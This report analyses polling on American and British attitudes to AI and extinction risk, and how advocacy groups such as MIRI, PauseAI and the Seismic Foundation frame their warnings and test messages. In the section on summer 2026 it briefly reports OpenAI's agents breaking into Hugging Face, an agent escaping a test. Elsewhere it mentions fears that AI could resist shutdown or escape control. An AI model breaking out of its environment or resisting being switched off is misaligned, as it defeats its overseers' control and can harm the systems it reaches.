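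| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | | | | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Pew Research Center: fewer jobs over 20 years | | | 64% | | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: fewer job opportunities | | | | 56% (April) | 70% (March) |

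The public seems to have become worried about AI in 2023, relaxed a little by some measures, and become worried again from 2025 onwards. As a result, hostility to AI has risen steeply since spring 2025 but is barely higher than it was in 2023.

Part of the second rise came from people making up their minds. Between Quinnipiac's first two polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life grew by 11 points. The share expecting more good fell by 4 points, from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. On education, the share expecting more harm grew by 10 points, to 64%. Other attitudes changed less. People trusted AI's information about as little as before, and the share who wanted more government regulation rose 5 points from 69%.

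Gallup found a similar reversal in whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who do rose for two years, reaching 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%. That is still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

The Reuters/Ipsos series has the most frequent recent readings, but it began only in March 2026. The Straits Times reported that 39% of respondents in September said AI has a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the margin of error on that difference is nearly 4 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

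### Fear of extinction

The best trend data on extinction comes from a YouGov question that asks people how concerned they are that AI might wipe out the human race. In a poll of 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, 43% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). A year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June.

| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
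|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| Around the start of December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| April 2025 | | 41% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |

By the middle of 2025, fear of extinction had therefore only returned to its 2023 level. The 6-point rise from March to June was also barely larger than sampling error. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the March poll had the same, the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

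Over roughly the same six months, general dislike of AI rose by 13 points, compared with 7 for concern about extinction. Between March and June 2025, the shares of people who were very concerned about dependence on technology, loss of human creativity, deepfakes and fewer face-to-face meetings each rose by 5 points. If campaigning about extinction had been the main cause, concern about extinction should have risen more than concern about deepfakes. It looks more as if people were turning against AI as a whole, and concern about extinction rose as part of that.

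Fear that AI will end humanity may have grown since 2023, but almost entirely among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and moderates stayed where they were, the national figure would now be 4 or 5 points higher than in 2023.

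### The parties changed places

Pew's flat national figure conceals two large movements in opposite directions.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderates in either party. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce employment rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%.

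In Politico's poll from mid-September 2026, equal shares of Harris and Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but more Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk of it (72% to 61%, adding up the figures in Blaze Media). That 11-point gap is fairly close to the 17 points between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's poll, especially since each candidate's voters include moderates. The gap was wider on a question about AI's risks in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

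Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 is one plausible cause, because he supports fast development of AI and people often adopt or reject a position according to who holds it. The timing fits Democrats well, since their concern did not change between 2023 and 2024 and then rose by 5 points in each of the next two years. It fits Republicans less well because their concern had already begun to fall in 2024. Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than other groups do, but that trust fell from 41% to 35% in the past year, the largest drop Gallup recorded for any political group. Their views therefore do not simply reflect growing trust in the industry.

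### Age, sex and income

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 44% of women and 32% of men said they were very concerned about AI. The share was nearly the same for college graduates (39%) and everyone else (38%). It was 39% or 40% in every income bracket except the highest, where 31% of people in households with more than $200,000 a year were very concerned. That group was also the most enthusiastic, with 16% very excited about AI, four times the share among households below $50,000.

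The polls disagree about age. Quinnipiac found hardly any difference in concern between Generation Z and baby boomers. In October, an AP-NORC poll found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, AP reported. Much of this conflict probably comes from what the polls asked about. Young people were more pessimistic about work, with 81% of Generation Z expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. But in May, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older adults both to think AI would bring economic gains for everyone and to fear that it would replace jobs they depend on.

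Young people's opinions have changed the most. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, their trust in business use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all grew from 29% to 41%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the same trend at Pew and connects it with jobs.

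Gallup's national figure was one point lower in 2026 than in 2023, so older people must have become less negative over those three years. If people under 30 are about a fifth of adults, their 17-point rise alone would have added 3.4 points to the national figure. The figure for everyone else must have fallen by about 5 points to offset that. National averages don't show this shift, just as they didn't show the exchange between the parties.

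### Personal use, jobs and data centres

On some questions, people who use AI regularly are more relaxed about it than other people. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of the whole public. Chapman's survey found that 46% of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never use it.

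Concern about extinction shows the opposite pattern. In an early YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. These comparisons don't show that using AI causes either attitude. People who find AI impressive may be quicker both to use it and to believe that a stronger version could be dangerous.

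Americans overall have not become more favourable towards AI as more of them have used it. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and the share who expected AI to do harm in their daily lives rose almost as fast. Young adults report knowing the most about AI, and their views of it have worsened more than those of any other age group.

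Fear for jobs matches the recent trend much better. The share of people expecting job losses rose during the same months as the share expecting harm, and the rise was large among young adults and Democrats, the two groups whose general opinion of AI got worse. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026.

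This change seems to be recent. YouGov found that 35% of American workers worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours in both July 2023 and June 2025, and that the share expecting fewer jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% to 31% in less than a year. But in Quinnipiac University polls, the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. It is still hard to tell whether worry about jobs turns people against AI, because people who have come to dislike AI for another reason may start predicting job losses too.

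Data centres are a more doubtful explanation. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. When opponents chose from a list of three reasons, 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People can object on these grounds without having any view on what AI might do. The best evidence of a trend is an AP poll quoted by Common Dreams, in which the share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two thirds in September 2026. That might have contributed to the Democrats' change of mind. But about 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centres whatever their party, so opposition to data centres can't easily explain why the parties moved apart.

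### The summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning about extinction. Other researchers then gave similar warnings, and AI companies called for a slowdown. These events drew more attention than any campaign group could have bought, so if alarming events change public opinion quickly, they should have changed it.

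General opinion barely responded. Between March and late September, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life fell from 55% to 53% in Quinnipiac University polls. The polls had margins of error of 3.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin on the difference is about 4.8, and the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. Most people already thought AI was moving too fast before the summer, with 71% saying so in a May YouGov poll. AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%, but a comparison between two pollsters can't show that the share fell.

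The break-in may have affected fear of extinction more. An agent escaping from a test has little bearing on whether AI helps people in their daily lives, so Quinnipiac's question about daily life could miss a change in how people see the larger danger. YouGov's extinction polls are too far apart in time to settle this. The rise among liberals happened sometime between 2023 and September 2026, and there are signs that much of it came before the break-in. In March 2026, YouGov asked a differently worded question and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were already concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In the same month, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI.

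The break-in and the resignation were also national news, which both conservatives and liberals saw. If these events alone had raised the fear of extinction, conservatives should have become at least slightly more worried, but YouGov's figures suggest that they did not. Perhaps the news mattered mostly to people whose politics already inclined them to distrust the AI industry or the president's support for it. American politics can't be the only cause, however, because worry was growing in Britain too, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported after a week of warnings about the technology.

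The summer's effect on mobilisation is easier to see, because PauseAI had a surge of new volunteers. Many of them had probably been worried for some time and took the news as a reason to act.

### Telling a campaign's effect from the news

A rise in concern during a campaign doesn't prove that the campaign caused it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, came out in September 2025, between YouGov's extinction poll of June 2025 and its poll of September 2026, and also between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. The book might have contributed to the changes in both series, but so might anything else that happened in those months, including other books, films and protests.

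The size of the country also makes the effects of campaigns hard to detect. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so moving a national poll by one percentage point means changing the minds of about 2.7 million people. Even in the week of Coxon's warning, PauseAI gained only 681 volunteers. A group could be very good at persuading the people it meets and still have no visible effect on any of these series. When a national figure rises by 5 points, the cause is almost certainly something that reached tens of millions of people, which in practice means news coverage, personal experience or party politics. Campaigns can affect news coverage, as the open letter did in 2023, but their influence is then part of the effect of the news and even harder to measure.

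Frequent polling around a sudden event would help show what moves opinion. If a pollster interviews 300 people a day and concern jumps the day after a resignation, the resignation is the likely cause, because campaigns seldom change their activity that abruptly. The polling has to start before the event. Politico's poll began when the September warnings were already in the news, so it has no earlier reading. The Reuters/Ipsos polls from August and September come closest, but the difference between them is small enough to be chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from two surveys of about 1,300 people each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. A third round would allow a comparison of opinion before and after the September warnings.

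A pollster could also re-interview the same people. Separate samples of 1,000 differ partly because they contain different individuals. If the share is near 50%, the margin of error on a change between two such samples is

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5/1,000 ) = 4.4 points.

When the same 1,000 people answer twice, and the correlation between their first and second answers is r, the margin of error for the change is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.7 it is 2.4 points, small enough to detect changes that separate samples would miss. A *panel* like this also shows whose opinions changed. For instance, it could show whether people who read about the Hugging Face break-in became more worried than people with similar earlier opinions who hadn't read about it. YouGov and Annenberg both draw their respondents from standing panels, so they could do this, but their published trends compare totals from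 each round.

Neither method isolates a campaign's effect, because people choose whether to engage with a campaign. A randomised experiment on whole towns would isolate it. For example, an organisation could pick 20 of 40 towns at random, hold stalls and meetings there for two months, and then compare opinion in the two groups. News of a new incident during those months would reach all 40 towns, so the comparison would still work.

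The trends reported so far come from national polls, none of which includes a comparison like this. Cost is probably one reason. The organisation would need about 4,800 interviews in each group of towns to bring the margin of error on the difference between the groups down to 2 points, and more in practice because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. That is several times the size of the polls in this section, and would only just be enough to detect an effect of 2 points. An online campaign would be even harder to test this way, since its videos would reach people in all 40 towns.

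## How advocacy groups present extinction risk to the public

Campaign groups have had almost no evidence of that kind, so they have chosen their messages largely by judgement, and they disagree. MIRI and PauseAI state the danger bluntly and ask for a halt. The Seismic Foundation advises campaigners to start with harms that people already worry about, such as lost jobs and risks to children, and then move on to more serious ones. Pull the Plug and the Future of Life Institute unite people with different complaints about AI behind a common cause.

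### Blunt warnings

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." MIRI (2025) repeated this one-sentence summary in an appeal for donations. The claim sets no date and leaves open whether people could survive a superintelligence built on much better science, but it treats extinction as certain if its condition is met. Yudkowsky and Soares support it by extrapolating from what researchers know about AI and how the companies behave. Their endorsers also help spread the message, and include the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. MIRI asks for an international halt to the AI race.

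Soares (2025) makes the case for speaking this way in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if a campaigner sounds embarrassed when mentioning extinction, they learn that the idea is embarrassing. Soares describes urging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start within three years.

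Soares also believes that a mild request undermines a grave warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that legislators weakened and passed in 2024 and the governor then vetoed. By his account, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He thinks politicians took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, because people who expected everyone to die would have asked for more. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

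Soares's better evidence comes from seeking endorsements for his and Yudkowsky's book. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. People who agree to read a whole book are also unusually patient, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a stranger would respond to its title on a poster.

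### The book campaign

MIRI wanted the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the best-seller lists because it expected this to bring national coverage. In a 2025 newsletter of the same name, MIRI offered two online events to people who ordered early and invited readers to compete in designing advertisements. On publication day it offered help to reading groups, possibly including copies of the book (*“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, 2025). The book reached seventh on the New York Times nonfiction list. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views, and journalists tended either to call the book essential or to dismiss it.

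The campaign cost far more than the book earned. MIRI gives no separate figure for the campaign, but it expected to spend about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025 and projected $3.2 million for outreach in 2026. It reports that strangers seem more aware of the issue, that meetings with policymakers go better, and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI was raising money when it reported these impressions, and it was still hoping to recruit someone to measure which arguments work. It also planned to write less itself and help other people warn the public, because it believes audiences are more likely to listen to sources they already trust.

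### PauseAI's version

PauseAI makes a less certain claim and a smaller request. After a London march in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) issued a press release that quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The release makes most of its case by citing authorities, and some of these citations support less than the release suggests.

| Claim | Support offered | How far the support goes |
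|---|---|---|
| We are on course to lose control of AI | Russell's judgement | It is one well-qualified opinion |
| If companies build superintelligence, most experts put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% | Russell again | He cites no survey |
| The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have warned of a severe risk | A statement they signed | They did not ask for a pause in it |
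| There is scientific consensus that superintelligence could be catastrophic | None | Many leading scientists agree, but LeCun and others do not |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause in principle | His own words | He can keep building until others agree to stop |

Russell's claim about "most experts" is the weakest part and needs better support than the release provides. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about half at most (38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded) gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They were asked about advanced AI in general, though, and might have given higher figures for superintelligence.

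PauseAI asked the companies' chief executives to say publicly that they support a pause. Anyone can check whether they have, which makes this a more practical first request than a treaty.

### Science fiction and helplessness

Critics of blunt warnings point out that these warnings sound like films. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in 2013 that Hollywood disasters may make it hard to convince the public that real ones could happen. Soares would blame an apologetic manner, like that of the London protester who kept saying sorry for how his fears sounded. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* puts more of the blame on vocabulary, such as social media posts that call AI models "shoggoths", after a fictional monster, without explaining the word. It argues that most people assume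 programmers wrote an AI's behaviour by hand, and that they are suitably alarmed when they learn otherwise. MIRI's phrase "grown, not crafted" conveys this point without jargon.

A related problem, raised by a commenter on Soares's essay, is that people often hear that they should act on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and have learned to ignore it. Soares replied that campaigners who think the danger is large should say so and stop retreating to the argument that even a small chance matters. Bengio relies more on the stakes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that the basic case for danger is convincing, so anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. That demand is reasonable, but a hurried listener could easily mistake it for the argument about tiny chances.

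Blunt warnings may also leave people like Dana, the nurse, more convinced of the danger but feeling helpless. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk among attendees at a Harvard event about the book rose from 50% to 70%, but a higher estimate doesn't mean that people will act. MIRI replies that the situation isn't hopeless, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. That answers fatalism, but it doesn't give Dana anything to do. ControlAI is just as blunt, and it helps people write to their lawmakers. The objection therefore seems to apply to warnings that don't give people something to do, and campaigners can fix that without softening the claim.

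### Letters and signatures

When critics dismiss extinction risk as science fiction, campaigners usually respond by listing people who have signed statements of concern. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone could sign it, and many who did had no expertise in AI, but the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes the signatories as more than 30,000 experts.

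The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach that May, with a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could sign it next to Hinton and Bengio. The executives' names were its greatest asset, because people rarely warn that their own product might cause human extinction. Campaigners still rely on those warnings. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, for example, says that top scientists, world leaders and "even AI company CEOs themselves" have warned of extinction.

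In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Bannon and Prince Harry, who are famous for reasons unrelated to AI. By asking for more, the institute lost the signatures of the heads of the three companies, whose earlier support had been the most surprising.

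Employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026. Few voters would recognise their names, but employees can see systems before the public does and may risk their careers by speaking, so it is hard to dismiss them as ignorant or self-serving. The obvious question is why they keep working there. Coxon avoided that question two months later by resigning from Anthropic before giving his warning.

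Signatures show that some informed people are worried, but not how many of their colleagues are, because nobody publishes a list of those who refused to sign. The attention signatures attract also fades. Both 2023 documents made news around the world, but the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalls that people soon moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction also fell between late 2023 and late 2024.

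### Starting from jobs and children

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a Centre for Future Generations paper written with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, argues that extinction is the wrong place to begin because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate anything that grows by doubling. A quantity that doubles every four months is 8 times larger after one year and 512 times larger after three. A story about the end of humanity also contains nothing from the listener's own life, unlike one about work, relationships or mental health. In the partners' message tests, jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and extinction had the least.

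The partners expect worry about jobs to reduce extinction risk indirectly, by raising the salience of AI and so putting pressure on politicians to pass structural measures that would also cover the severe risks. A campaigner following this plan might ask Dana whether her hospital intends to let software decide how many nurses a ward needs, and who would be responsible if a patient died. Dana might then write to her member of Congress to ask for independent testing of such software. If the government appointed inspectors and wrote rules for hospital systems, it could later use both for more dangerous ones. Dana would also have learned that the software's makers can't fully predict what it will do, which would help her understand the argument about superintelligence.

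Pull the Plug begins its website with people who are losing jobs or struggling to start careers. It then discusses the record of social media companies and teenagers' use of chatbots, saying that one in four teenagers in Britain use them for mental health support. It mentions AI in the government, the army, the police and the courts only after this, along with Nobel prize winners' fear that AI might "go rogue" once essential infrastructure depends on it. The campaigners describe themselves as ordinary people and say that nobody should need expertise to have a say in a democracy. They ask for binding citizens' assemblies.

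The items on that page are connected by distrust of a few technology companies. A reader could agree with all of them and still not know why an AI might resist being switched off, or that some of those prize winners fear extinction. The page may well attract people, but it does little to teach them about the larger danger.

The main objection to starting from near harms is that campaigners might win laws that don't reduce the risk of extinction. A ban on companion chatbots for children would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence. Supporters reply that laws widen once they exist. Britain's Online Safety Act owed much to concern about children on social media, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots, though it is still far from controlling the most powerful systems. California offers less support for the theory. In 2025 it passed one law on companion chatbots and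 another on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the second, had already written SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic risk, so the second law can't be credited to the first.

The other objection is that the approach looks deceptive. Dana might feel used if she learned that the person who asked about her ward had cared only about extinction. Soares similarly considers it cowardly for someone whose real fear is superintelligence to talk about terrorists making bioweapons because everyone agrees that would be bad. But plenty of campaigners do care about jobs, and for them the opening is sincere. Others could avoid the problem by mentioning their larger worry, at least briefly, in the first conversation.

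### Coalitions

Coalition-builders hope politicians will notice when people who disagree about almost everything want the same thing. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, listed the crowd's concerns at the London march as safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity. "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down," he said, according to the newsletter Transformer. Lurken of Pull the Plug told the newsletter that campaigners can discuss both present harms and less likely but very serious future ones without setting them against each other. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success of coalition building.

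In their joint statement, as summarised in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the marchers share the broad claim that AI should be safe and that the public should control it democratically. The specific requests come from different partners and include binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. These two requests could conflict, since an assembly that PauseAI helped to create might hear the experts and vote to continue the research, rejecting PauseAI's main demand.

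The Future of Life Institute built a wider coalition for its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people attended, and that speakers and guests included actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. In March, the institute had issued 33 principles, including some that almost anyone could accept, such as that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies should answer for its effects.

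The speakers agreed less on policy. Sanders, the left-wing senator, warned that AI could escape human control. He promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, said "We're not doomers" and called for restrictions on sharing chips, technology and knowledge with China and for the removal of all Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories. A pause treaty would need each country to check what the other was building, which seems hard to do if they had cut off contact between their scientists. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative writer had likewise said that he shared nearly all of Sanders's fears but expected to disagree with him over solutions, because he distrusts sweeping regulation.

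This is the strongest reason to worry that coalitions dilute the demand. Some campaigners add that the policies they want are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they properly understand the danger, and that speeches about other grievances distract from it. Coalition-builders can reply that people may have different reasons for making the same request. For example, Bannon and Hinton both signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which made a single, specific demand. The Assembly was a similarly broad coalition, but what it asked for was less specific.

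It is too early to say what the Assembly achieved. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, but AI companies had called for a slowdown that weekend, so she had other reasons to speak up.

### Do warnings help the companies?

Some critics think talk of extinction helps AI companies' business by making their products seem very powerful. Some safety campaigners share this suspicion. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* suggests that AI companies may be overselling how close they are to transformative systems to attract investors, and that people who fear those systems are especially likely to believe them. One commenter on the piece described workers whose managers buy a chatbot subscription and then raise everyone's targets by 40%. To these workers, campaigners who say AI is improving fast sound like their managers.

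The suspicion is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products. It is a weaker argument against campaigners, who want governments to forbid those products, and it can't explain why people with no stake in the companies give the same warning. Fear of the technology also doesn't automatically lead to praise for it. Trump answered the companies' call for a slowdown by describing the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. A subtler danger is that if the companies are the best-known source of the warning, politicians may also treat them as the ones who should deal with it. According to NPR, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that same weekend that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing safety.

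Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. A 2023 editorial in Nature made this argument in its title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (cited in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023). The effect may not exist among ordinary readers. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, stories about existential risk did not reduce concern about immediate harms. But extinction could still crowd out present harms in parliaments, where time for debate is limited, and in newspapers, where space is limited.

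### Honesty and simplification

*Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the MIRI book, observes that both sides of the argument over tone say what they honestly believe, and that each also thinks its own message is better publicity. Moderates expect caution to keep them on good terms with universities, industry and government, while MIRI expects the public to be tired of cautious language. Since neither side sees a trade-off between honesty and publicity, neither has much reason to check whether its message works.

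A blunt message can also be inaccurate. The central sentence of MIRI's book includes conditions about techniques and understanding, and the title leaves out both. Most people who see the title will never open the book. Simplifying an argument can also weaken its logic. In an Asterisk Magazine review, which a commenter quotes under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Clara Collier says the book is more accessible and up to date than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but less coherent.

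Some simplifications are harmless. The phrase "grown, not crafted" leaves out nearly everything about how engineers train an AI, but nobody who later learned the details would feel misled. People might feel misled, however, if they learned that "most experts" meant about half at most, or that company heads quoted in favour of a pause had signed a statement that did not mention one. Such mistakes are easy to avoid, and opponents can use them to discredit the rest of the message.

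Soares recommends treating the danger as obvious. One commenter replied that this annoys people who don't find it obvious, because they start to wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid. Soares answered that he never meant anyone to feign certainty, and that a campaigner can tell a senator plainly what they believe and add that the senator doesn't have to agree. Another commenter noticed that in all of Soares's examples of good speech the speaker stated their own view, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while in the bad examples the speaker pressed the listener to agree.

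## What message tests have found

In at least two tests, one in the United States and one in Britain, researchers ranked arguments about AI by how much they made people want to act, and extinction came last in both. In other experiments, people who read about extinction became more worried about it. These results are compatible because the rankings compared extinction with other subjects, such as jobs, while the experiments measured whether reading about extinction changes people's beliefs at all.

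### Ranking messages in the United States

The Seismic Foundation and its partners surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The Centre for Future Generations reports that the team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

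Survey researchers call this method *MaxDiff*, short for maximum difference scaling. It stops people from giving every message top marks, as they often do when a pollster asks for ratings. The simplest way to score a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

The 1,063 people each answered 15 questions with four messages per question, which made 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. As an invented example, suppose people picked a message about jobs as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 600 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 600)/3,540, or +0.17. A message about extinction that people picked as the most compelling 600 times and as the least compelling 1,200 times would score −0.17.

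Each question adds one pick to the "most compelling" total and one to the "least compelling" total, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, however compelling the messages are overall. MaxDiff can therefore rank messages, but it can't show that the top-ranked message persuades or mobilises anyone.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least, which suggests that campaigners can approach the subject in several ways and still do well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, with existential risk last. The poor result on mental health was largely due to one message, a line from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages averaged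 zero. With only three messages per subject, one weak message can greatly lower the average, so a better message about existential risk might have scored higher.

According to the paper's abstract, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the breakdown by age. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

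An average score also doesn't show how divided people are. If a fifth of American adults found extinction the most compelling subject and half found it the least compelling, it would score badly, even though that fifth is more than 50 million people. A group that needs a few thousand volunteers should care more about how many people find a message gripping than about its average score.

People in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning subject, but rarely saw losing one as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They might therefore pick a message about jobs as the most compelling and still not write to anyone about it.

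### A trial of 11 arguments in Britain

Social Change Lab found that a different argument ranked first when it tested 11 on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial was randomised and preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. The arguments covered harms including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the Lab reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, although people mention them most often without prompting, and extinction ranked last.

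On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably measures each argument relative to the best one. Such an index can make a modest difference look enormous, and a score of 14 doesn't mean 14% of readers would act.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. That is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which argument got people to sign. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal, each group had about 315 people. With a quarter of people signing, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

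1.96 × √( 2 × 0.25 × 0.75/315 ) = 6.8 points.

The Lab could therefore detect a large gap between the best and worst arguments on the petition, but it could not reliably rank the ones in the middle.

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The Lab could randomise which argument people read but not how they felt about it. People who already distrust big companies may both get angry more easily and sign more petitions. If so, making an audience angrier would not produce more signatures.

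The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter by researchers who follow opposition to AI, gives a different top result from the Lab's research. It reports that AI warfare caused the most concern and infers that warfare is the most likely subject to start a protest movement. If the newsletter is right about concern, the Lab's ranking of willingness to act contradicts that inference, because a different harm made people most willing to act.

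The environmental result deserves some caution because one of the Lab's donors stands to benefit from it. The article that reports the result calls on foundations to pay for campaigns against data centres and praises the Climate Emergency Fund for doing so. That fund is a donor to the Lab, according to the Lab's application on Manifund. The extinction message's place at the bottom of the ranking is easier to trust, because the Lab had promised its findings to AI safety campaigners, many of whom would have liked that message to do well.

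### Why jobs won in one test and the environment in the other

In the United States, Seismic did not test any messages about the environment, the subject that did best in the British trial. The British trial included damage to relationships but had no separate argument about children and chatbots, one of Seismic's two strongest subjects. These two studies therefore can't show whether messages about children or data centres would do better if tested against each other.

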